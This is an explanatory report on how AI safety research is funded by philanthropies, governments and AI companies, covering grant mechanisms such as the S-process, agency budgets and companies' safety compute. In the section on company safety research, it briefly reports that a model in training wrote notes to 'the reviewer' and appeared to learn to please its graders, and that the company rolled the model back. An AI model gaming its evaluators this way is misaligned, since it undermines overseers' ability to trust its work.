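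Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to make the theory and experiments behind alignment more rigorous. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, leads it. The founding team also includes members of the institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, a small research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported.

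According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. It provides $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Resolution plans to use AI systems for part of the theoretical work, and argues that they have only recently become good enough to help. If so, the work has become more tractable since 2023, which would partly offset its having become less neglected. However, Resolution could hardly have raised the money without believing this, so its results will be better evidence than the announcement.

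Coefficient's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI support the expansion of organisations it already knows. Redwood is known for research on AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Its grant of more than $70 million is meant to let it expand. Epoch AI's $68 million comes to nearly $23 million a year. Coefficient says the total is more than double its support over the previous four years, which therefore averaged less than $8.5 million a year. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, with more work on testing models and a new programme on the economics of AI.

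The funder encourages organisations like these to propose larger budgets, including for computing and for salaries that can compete for the best candidates. This may be a good way to expand a proven team. But an investigator who has helped persuade a grantee to expand has a stake in the plan, so this is an awkward time to require fewer other people to approve it.

Coefficient moved even faster for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It approved an initial $10 million for his Mathematical AI Safety Institute 12 days after first speaking with him. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported that it hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and have 30 to 100 by that September. At the $240,000 to $500,000 a year estimated earlier for each researcher, $10 million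 would support 20 to 42 people for a year, and 100 people would cost $24 million to $50 million a year. A quick first grant can be a sensible way to test an idea, but if the institute hires as planned, Coefficient will soon have to decide whether to make a much larger grant.

### Looking for founders

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people who would start new AI safety organisations. It says that it and other funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. Extra money can't fix this if too few people apply for it. Coefficient's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. The funder wants people to build similar institutions for AI.

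The smallest grants, of $200,000 to $2 million, give founders nine to eighteen months to develop an idea and assemble a team. Grants of $2 million to $20 million pay for launching an organisation and expanding it over the next eighteen months to three years. Beyond that, an exceptional team could get $200 million or more. Founders who make progress early can apply for the next level before their first grant runs out.

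At Coefficient Giving, promising candidates submit a proposal and then pitch at a short meeting, although the strongest can go straight to the meeting. The funder aims to decide quickly afterwards. To keep the number of submissions manageable, it automatically rejects those that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI or that its software flags as AI-written. It also employs talent scouts and pays a bounty for referring a successful founder.

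The Tailwind programme starts with a list of organisations that Coefficient, its funder, thinks should exist, whereas an ordinary grantmaker chooses among plans that other people have made. Coefficient also encourages founders to propose their own ideas, but those hoping for $20 million are likely to pay attention to what is on the list.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on a panel of outside evaluators, called recommenders, and an algorithm. The recommenders read the applications and discuss them over several months. The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

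Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally have to win a speculation grant before they enter a full funding round. Someone trusted by Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, or by one of the fund's advisers approves this grant, and most recipients get the money within a month. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), a full round takes six to eight months, so the early grant helps applicants who can't wait that long.

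At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each recommender states a marginal value function for each applicant, which shows how valuable each further dollar would be given what the applicant has already received (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). This value normally falls as the total rises. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving a small amount ($1,000 in one early round) to the applicant with the highest marginal value for that recommender, until the money runs out.

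A small example shows how this works. Ana and Ben have $600,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000, so each has three turns. They have scored three applicants, a theory group, a testing lab and a training course:

| Applicant | Ana's value for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 | Ben's value for the 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, 8, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Testing lab | 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 4 |
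| Training course | 1, 0, 0 | 6, 4, 2 |

1. Ana gives $100,000 to the theory group, which she values at 10.
2. Ben gives $100,000 to the testing lab, which he values at 7.
3. Ana returns to the theory group, whose second $100,000 is worth 8 to her. The lab already has its first $100,000, so another would be worth only 4.
4. Ben now prefers the training course, at 6, to more money for the lab, at 5.
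5. Ana gives the theory group its third $100,000, at 5.
6. Ben gives the lab its second $100,000, at 5.

The theory group receives $300,000, the lab $200,000 and the course $100,000. If the algorithm had always funded the applicant with the highest average score, the lab would have received $300,000 and the theory group $200,000. Taking turns favours an applicant that one recommender loves, even if another sees no value in it. The fund intends this, and warns that its results don't represent the panel's average opinion.

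A process in which an unusual idea needs only one strong supporter suits hits-based giving. The Long-Term Future Fund has used a more conventional method, in which fund managers score an application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average is high enough. Under this method, a proposal that divides the managers would do worse than one they all mildly like.

A weakness of the turn-taking method is that a recommender can gain by being dishonest. Suppose Ben claims that the testing lab is worthless and spends all three turns on the training course. Ana still funds the theory group on her first two turns, but on her third she sees that the lab has no funding and gives it $100,000. The result is worth 19 points by Ben's true values, up from 18 when he was honest, and 25 by Ana's, down from 34.

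Real funding rounds have some protection against this. Recommenders discuss their evaluations and revise them, so one who gave a popular lab a zero might have to explain it. The funder also decides how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. Neither safeguard would catch a slightly understated score.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had twelve recommenders, divided into a main group of six and two groups of three with a special interest in freedom and fairness. All of them could fund any applicant. The fund also added an artificial recommender whose values were an average of everyone's, which gave broadly popular applicants some extra help. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reported $34.33 million in total recommendations, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimated that about 86% of it went to AI.

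Applicants succeeded in both ways. MIRI was recommended for $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from the three people in the freedom group and only $46,000 from the six in the main group. It would probably have received far less under a pure averaging system. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the artificial average.

An elaborate algorithm can't make up for rushed judgements. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) describes working well beyond the required hours as a recommender in 2024 and 2025 and still being unable to investigate every promising application seriously, which made relying on rules of thumb inevitable. Some scores like those in the table may reflect little more than an hour's reading, despite their apparent precision.

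Mowshowitz also objects to judging groups only by what the next dollar will do. Suppose two groups each have one vital project and several optional ones. One group pays for its vital project first. The other spends its money on the optional work, then announces that the vital project will close without help. The next dollar appears to do more good at the second group, so a funder who considers only that dollar rewards the threat. Recommenders can correct for this by scoring what an organisation achieves overall, but the algorithm is designed to use estimates of what the next dollar will do.

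### Regranting and the case of Timaeus

In regranting, a funder gives individuals budgets to give out as grants on their own judgement. Manifund has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $150,000 each.

Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A researcher may know a few talented people whose work a foundation would take months to discover. But the researcher will fund the best opportunities in that circle first, so this advantage may disappear as the budget grows. Manifund sensibly starts many people with small budgets and gives more to those who choose well.

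Mowshowitz makes a similar case for local knowledge. If a project is obviously good and easy to understand, a large funder has probably funded it already. The remaining projects include many that funders have rejected. Someone who knows why a good project has no money, for example because nobody has heard of it, is less likely to fund one that others had good reason to reject.

Timaeus is Manifund's best example of early funding. Four regrantors gave it its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $426,000 for it later that year and another $276,000 in 2025. In 2026 the group merged into Resolution, which then received $160 million.

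Manifund calculates the return on the first grant as if it had bought shares in Timaeus. On that basis, the $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regranting programme had given away in total. The calculation values the merged organisation at $160 million, which is the amount another philanthropist agreed to pay for future research rather than a market price. The calculated return would therefore be the same even if that research failed.

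The calculation also assumes that the first grant deserves the credit for what followed. Without it, Timaeus might never have started, or it might have started a few months later with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which case the regrantors' money added only a few months of work. Manifund was raising money for its next round when it published the figure, and it chose its examples after seeing how they turned out.

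Some of the smaller grants are more convincing because they led to tools that people use. In July 2023, regrantors gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, for six months of interpretability work. Bloom released a software library that many researchers now use, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both used Neuronpedia's tools. Other grants might eventually have led to the same results, but these did so cheaply.

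### Do the grantmakers know enough about grantmaking?

Critics complain that AI safety funders have hired people who understand AI and effective altruism but not grantmaking. In 2025, one critic read the public biographies of AI safety staff at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Several of these funders had rejected an advocacy group he led, so he may be biased, but he also has direct experience of how they explain their decisions. He found that the explanations were vague and included no scores.

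Traditional funders often publish a list of criteria and the points each is worth. In American homelessness funding, for example, a housing programme might earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants know what the funder wants, and a grantmaker who likes one of them has to either justify the score under the criteria or explain the exception. Many AI safety funders rely on an overall judgement instead, which makes favouritism harder to detect, even for the person doing it.

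The argument for formal criteria is weaker in research than in a field like housing, where a funder can count apartments. A funder that awarded points for papers would get more papers, and they would probably be shorter. Someone from a traditional foundation is also unlikely to know enough about the subject to judge whether an alignment proposal is new or whether an experiment would settle anything. Formal applications take up researchers' time, and Mowshowitz argues that constantly having to justify one's work to funders distorts the work.

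Funders also have reason to decide quickly. A researcher between jobs may accept one elsewhere if a funder takes six months to decide, and a safety method may be useless if it arrives after the system it was meant for. For a $25,000 regrant, a long investigation could easily take more of everyone's time than the mistakes it prevents would justify.

That argument gets weaker as grants get larger. One extra reviewer working full time for a month might cost $20,000, which is most of a $25,000 grant but about 0.01% of $160 million. Large funders could also borrow the most useful part of traditional practice without adopting a points system. Before the money goes out, an investigator could write down what the grantee should have achieved after a year and how likely that is, and someone else could later check. This would take a few hours and wouldn't delay the grant. After 50 grants, hits-based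 funders could see whether their confident predictions came true more often than their doubtful ones, which is the evidence they most lack.

The last $52 million of Resolution's grant is conditional, but the conditions concern hiring and computing needs. The group could meet them by growing quickly, even if it had learned nothing about alignment.

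## How governments pay for safety research and what they expect from it

Coefficient Giving approved Jacob Tsimerman's first grant in 12 days. Governments can't approve grants that quickly because public money usually has to pass through a national budget, a department and an open competition before it reaches a researcher. But governments can plan several years ahead if they choose to, and they can employ safety researchers themselves.

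### From a national budget to a research project

In Britain, the Treasury first divides money among departments. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set their day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and their investment budgets until 2029–30. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology got £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Parliament still votes on the department's spending each year.

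DSIT then divides its research money among several bodies. Three of them fund or carry out AI safety research, and DSIT (2025) planned these budgets for them, in millions of pounds:

| Body | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
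| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

UKRI oversees the research councils, which run funding competitions for researchers in every field. ARIA backs ambitious projects that may well fail. Only the AI Security Institute, which is part of DSIT, works entirely on the risks of AI. It employs researchers and gives grants to outsiders.

The department treats these figures as a guide. It can move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and add to those that do well. This is sensible, but it could hurt an institute that hires slowly, because unfilled jobs leave money unspent and the department may give that money to someone else.

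In the United States, Congress normally has to pass two laws to fund an agency's work. The first authorises the agency to spend up to a certain amount for a purpose, and the second, which Congress is supposed to pass every year, provides the money. A bill that authorises $20 million a year for a research centre can therefore become law without the centre receiving that much.

### Research inside the British state

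The AI Security Institute grew out of the British government's 2023 taskforce on foundation models. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and offers them priority access to the leading models, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

Access is the main advantage of doing research inside the state. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both listed vulnerabilities found by the institute in the documentation for their mid-2026 models. A university group might have found the same faults, but a company would be less likely to give it access before release. The institute's results also reach ministers easily, since its chief technology officer is the prime minister's AI adviser. However, it has no direct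 regulatory powers, so it depends on companies' cooperation.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the "AI Security Institute", and ministers said it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. The language of its grant calls also changed. Before the renaming, the institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* defined AI safety as protecting society from "present and future harms". The renamed institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for areas critical to national security, such as the misuse of AI, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

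The institute's research changed less than its name suggests. The institute still paid about £4 million for 20 projects on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other important systems come to rely on AI (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). It also began a much larger grant programme on alignment, which concerns safety as much as security in the usual sense.

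DSIT intended the institute's budget of £60 million a year only to maintain its current operations until 2030. The institute's budget in 2025/26 was £66 million. With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real-terms cut of one sixth. Meanwhile, the models it had to test were becoming more capable and more numerous.

The plan lasted a year before the new chancellor, John Healey, gave the institute another £120 million in his first Budget, in October 2026. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), doesn't give the period the money covers. If the institute receives it evenly over the last three years of DSIT's plan, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

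### Grants to outsiders

The AI Security Institute's 100 technical staff can't cover every subject that might help with AI safety, so the institute also pays outsiders. Its Challenge Fund offers universities, research bodies and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* requires applicants to propose work that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right test for a public funder, for the reasons given earlier about grants that change nothing, but applicants have an incentive to claim they pass it.

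The Alignment Project is several times larger. The AI Security Institute opened it on 30 July 2025, with applications due by 10 September (*The Alignment Project*, 2025). More than 800 applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff judged every application on its relevance, feasibility and originality, the team's ability, and whether anyone could act on the results. They invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the proposals in depth, and 60 won grants.

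About one applicant in 13 succeeded. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. The winners came from eight countries and worked in subjects as different as economics and pure mathematics.

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system with one main part that proposes explanations and another that checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which makes the separate review stage important.

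Another grant supports economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They study how to design rules and incentives that lead to a good result even when people have private information and their own interests, and they want to apply this to AI systems. They are especially interested in the fact that a developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with an employee. This may allow ways to control AI that have no human equivalent.

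The Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The researchers will test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, to find out whether this lets them steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

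The £27 million includes private as well as public money. The project started with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 it had raised another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) also contributed, as did Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, whose grants are already included in the earlier philanthropic totals.

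This arrangement has an advantage over companies' own grant programmes, because a company can pay for research without choosing who does it. In DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese argues that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. However, a public programme could start to rely on company contributions and avoid research that its sponsors would dislike. None of the three projects above seems to show this, but the institute chose them as showcases.

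DSIT and the institute both promised a second round for the summer of 2026. According to a later notice on the project's website, applications had closed and the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice included no reason. Members of the institute's alignment team left that June to help found Resolution, so the institute may have had fewer people to run another competition.

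The institute rejected 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals in its first round. It could still learn how much its grants mattered by contacting those applicants after two years. If most had done the work anyway with other money, the grants would have mattered less than they seemed to.

### ARIA's bet on mathematical guarantees

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's funding. The programme aims to build a mathematical model of the place where an AI system will work, such as an electricity grid, and to define exactly what would be unsafe there. Before the system acts, software would check a proof that the proposed action stays within those limits.

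Trout thought companies had too little reason to pay for this kind of research. It could also fail in a way that is hard to notice, because a proof applies only to the mathematical model. If the model leaves out something important about the real grid, an action can pass the check and still cause a blackout.

ARIA exists to take such risks. Its chair argues in ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* that good stewardship of public money includes being willing to redirect it when projects don't work out. DSIT plans to more than double the agency's budget by 2029/30, but ARIA works in many fields, and the plan doesn't show how much of the increase will go to AI safety.

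### The United States

In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) held an open competition, the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, for researchers to design machine-learning systems whose safety they could establish with high confidence. Open Philanthropy covered a quarter of the cost, and the NSF paid the rest, about $7.5 million a year, or less than 0.1% of its budget.

The American counterpart of Britain's institute is in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits a September 2026 executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as described in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence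 Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

The US centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about one eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the gap at almost six to one because it also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings the centre's funding to about $15 million.

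The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies replace old computer systems. Since May 2025 the fund has preferred that borrowers repay in full, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If the centre has to repay the full loan, it will owe as much as it normally receives from Congress in a year.

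Many members of Congress want to give the centre more money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer reports another obstacle, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

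The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also proposed $100 million for the centre. It included a provision overriding many state laws on AI, which most Democrats and several prominent AI safety groups opposed. One group ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks this made other politicians less willing to propose compromises on AI safety, but admits liking the draft and doubts it would have passed anyway. The groups had a reasonable case for protecting strong state laws, and the centre's budget was a small part of a bill of nearly 300 pages.

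### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada founded an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It offered up to C$1 million of its research money through Britain's Alignment Project for work by Canadian researchers, according to CIFAR (2025), the Canadian research organisation that handles the contribution.

In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million in contracts for technical work to help its AI Office assess dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models. The office has to enforce the EU's AI Act against the companies that make these models, so it can specify the work it needs. Contracts suit that purpose well, but they leave researchers little room to choose what they study.

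Singapore set up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. The centre also works on privacy technology, so the S$50 million overstates Singapore's spending on AI safety.

These programmes are small compared with private giving. The British institute's £60 million is about $80 million, while Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, some of it for later years.

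### Trust, security and growth

Governments give different reasons for the same research, depending on whom they are addressing. The Alignment Project's website for applicants warns that people may be unable to understand or control future systems. Ministers announcing the awards also mentioned this risk, but they emphasized public services and jobs more. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on".

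By the October 2026 Budget, security had become a more prominent argument for funding. Healey called national security the first duty of any government, and the Budget promised £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Events had made this argument easier to make. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies took websites offline two days before the announcement, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

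The Treasury argued that Britain will gain economically from AI only if businesses and public services can withstand AI-enabled attacks, and that protection gives investors the confidence to build there. Industry seems to agree. The trade association techUK had asked for the institute to receive more money, and in *Budget Bytes* (2026) it welcomed the increase and praised the institute's technical expertise and international influence.

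American politicians talk more about competition with other countries. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research, along with quantum science and other fields, as a way to make the country more competitive. Competitiveness is a good argument for funding AI research in general, but a weaker one for funding research that might lead the government to delay an American product.

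Britain's budgets also favour growth over safety. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, and the government has offered up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies. Before the October increase, the AI Security Institute was due to receive £240 million over the same four years. Some of UKRI's money will pay for research that makes AI more reliable, so these totals overstate the contrast.

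### Does safety research make people use AI?

A grant increases adoption only if the researcher finds a method that works, an AI company uses it, and the company's product behaves better as a result. Customers then have to learn about the improvement, believe it is real, and use AI more because of it.

The February 2026 announcement contains no evidence for any of these steps. It claims that progress on alignment will increase trust and ultimately adoption, but cites no survey or experiment. The examples of successful adoption in the October announcement don't provide evidence either. HM Treasury reports that the National Health Service uses AI to help analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, and that doctors now identify 11.5% more suspected lung cancers within 24 hours. The announcement doesn't credit alignment research with this. A hospital choosing such a tool mainly needs to know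 how many tumours it misses, and can find out by testing it on X-rays.

The claim is more plausible for AI agents that act on their own. A bank might reasonably refuse to let an agent move money until it has good evidence that the agent will follow instructions in unusual situations. Existing tests can't provide much of that evidence, but better alignment methods might. The projects described above are led by researchers and justified as a way to support deployment, but they are years away from reassuring a bank, if they ever do.

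Safety research might also help adoption by preventing a disaster that would turn the public against AI. Nuclear power is the usual comparison, since accidents at a few plants damaged the industry in many countries. This may be the best version of the government's argument, but it is also the hardest to test, because success would mean that no disaster happened.

Good research should sometimes reduce AI adoption. If the institute finds that a product gives criminals useful help with cyberattacks, the right response is to delay it. A government that judged the institute by how much people used AI would give it a reason to be reassuring. A better measure would be whether people trust the systems that deserve it and avoid the others.

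The institute could test this fairly cheaply by giving independent test results to half of a group of hospitals or small companies that were about to choose an AI product, and leaving the other half with the sellers' own information. A year later, it could compare how many in each group had bought a product, and how many had bought one that went wrong. This would show whether evaluations affect adoption, but not whether alignment research does, because its effects are slower and less direct.

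Research can't increase public trust if the public never sees it. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which American officials crash cars into walls and publish the results. The American centre also published reports on how AI models performed until the Trump administration stopped it from doing so in June 2026.

### Politics, deadlines and pay

The publication ban was one of several disruptions at the centre that year. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to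 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Some observers think the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Critics worry that officials will soften its findings to please the AI industry. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that can't publish unwelcome results would be worse than an independent one.

Britain's institute has faced less disruption. It began under a Conservative government, got a new name under Labour and received its largest funding increase from a chancellor who had just taken office. A change of government doesn't have to disrupt safety research, but researchers can't know in advance whether the next one will.

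Annual budgets add to the uncertainty. For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57%. Congressional negotiators instead agreed on $8.8 billion, slightly less than the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. They announced this in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year and after the longest government shutdown in American history. The next year, Congress had again passed none of its regular spending bills by 1 October 2026, and a stopgap law kept the government running until 11 December, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). These delays and proposed cuts make it hard for a professor to promise a student four years of funding, even if Congress usually rejects the cuts.

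The Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening to its first awards, including more than five months after the application deadline. That isn't unreasonable for a competition with 800 entries, but it is slow for someone between jobs. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months in its 2025 call.

Governments also struggle to pay AI researchers what companies do. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty". The 2023 overview assumed $600,000 a year for each safety employee at OpenAI or Anthropic. At that rate, the American centre's $10 million would pay for fewer than 17 people. Some researchers will accept much less because they like the work or think it important. But companies are no longer the only competition, since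 Resolution's grant alone is worth about twice the British institute's annual budget.

### Is there research only a government can fund?

The usual reply to these complaints is that some research is too large, too slow or too unpopular for anyone else to pay for. Governments do have the money. DSIT plans to spend £58.5 billion on research over four years, and the AI Security Institute's original £240 million is 0.4% of that. If ministers gave AI safety 5% of that budget, they could spend more than £700 million a year on it without raising taxes. They have so far committed far less, and philanthropists are paying for the largest new organisations.

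The argument that governments are well suited to funding slow research is stronger. A research council doesn't close when its founder loses interest or a share price falls, and Britain's four-year budgets last longer than most philanthropic grants. ARIA can keep funding work on mathematical guarantees that may not be useful for a decade. But governments provide this stability only when they protect a programme from yearly budget fights, which Congress has not done for the American centre.

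The case for government funding is weakest for unpopular research. Governments can fund work that companies dislike, such as a search for faults in products the companies are about to sell. They are less dependable when the results embarrass the government itself or an industry it wants to promote. Private donors can support unpopular research without asking voters, and have often done so.

The case for government funding is stronger when research needs legal powers or secret information. Intelligence agencies know things about hostile hackers that no foundation can learn, and Britain's AI Security Institute already works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. A legislature could also require companies to let government researchers examine a model before release. The British and American institutes can't require this themselves, so they still need the companies' permission.

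Governments may also come to depend on AI companies for resources. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the Treasury and free use of OpenAI and Anthropic models worth up to £200 million at the companies' own prices.

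## What AI companies spend on safety and why

Inside an AI company, the safety team and the teams that build products and train stronger models all have to ask managers for staff and computing time.

### How a safety team gets its resources

Hiring is the simplest part of resourcing a safety team. A manager approves a number of jobs, and the team tries to fill them before a rival company hires the same candidates. Computing time is harder to plan because a promising experiment can suddenly need far more of it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes how managers at OpenAI reassessed the computing budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with a new project could ask for extra time on the company's chips, called "flex" compute, but senior managers could refuse.

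Anthropic also moves computing power among research, model development, customers and internal use. The prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), describes this computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Customers have historically wanted more of it than Anthropic could supply, so an hour of chip time spent on safety is an hour the company could have sold or used to train a stronger model. The real cost of that hour may be well above the price of running the chip.

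The main advantage of doing safety research inside a company is access to unreleased models. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model still in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It seemed to be learning to please whoever graded the work. The company went back to an earlier copy of the model, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks that had taught it the habit. An outsider who receives a finished model can't catch or correct a problem during training. The lost training was also a safety expense, though it probably wouldn't appear in a safety team's budget.

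Much safety work happens outside the safety team. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* notes that many of its goals need large efforts across the company. The head of a safety team usually can't order another department to help, so the team needs an ally senior enough to do so. According to Kahn's sources, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, was the only member of its team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power.

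### What the companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish their safety budgets. Google DeepMind also hasn't published the share of its computing that it uses for safety, so there is no company figure to replace the 2023 overview's rough estimate of $5 million a year.

OpenAI's superalignment team alone still had about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, and the company had safety researchers on other teams too. The overview's guess was 5 to 20 safety staff for the whole company. At the overview's rate of $600,000 per person, those 25 people would cost $15 million a year, twice the overview's estimate for all of OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it currently spends on safety or what share of its computing goes to it.

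Anthropic has published more. In September 2026, it estimated that safety had received about 6% of its research computing during one week in July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI systems. Gan notes that these figures rely on best-effort labels, because Anthropic generally plans its computing as a whole instead of assessing each workload separately. The company's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research and described the returns on it as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

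Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing spending, which leaves at least 73% for research, free users and internal use. If research took 73% of the total, safety's 6% share of research spending was roughly $390 million for the half-year. If research took only 50%, safety's share was roughly $270 million.

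That estimate extrapolates from one week in July to the six months before it, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, it is many times the overview's estimate of $32 million for all companies' safety teams in 2023. One company's safety computing would be worth $540 million to $780 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Totals that leave out company budgets therefore miss a large part of the field's spending.

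Gan cites a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists that called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that share.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led it. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

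The wording allowed very different plans. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by then, the team might have expected 2,000 of them in each of the four years, or 500 a year, adding up to 20% over the four years. It might also have expected 100 to 200 a year for the first three years and the remaining 1,400 to 1,700 in the last. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which plan it meant.

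The pledge also covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total had doubled every year, a fixed 2,000 chips would have fallen from 20% of the total to 2.5% in three years.

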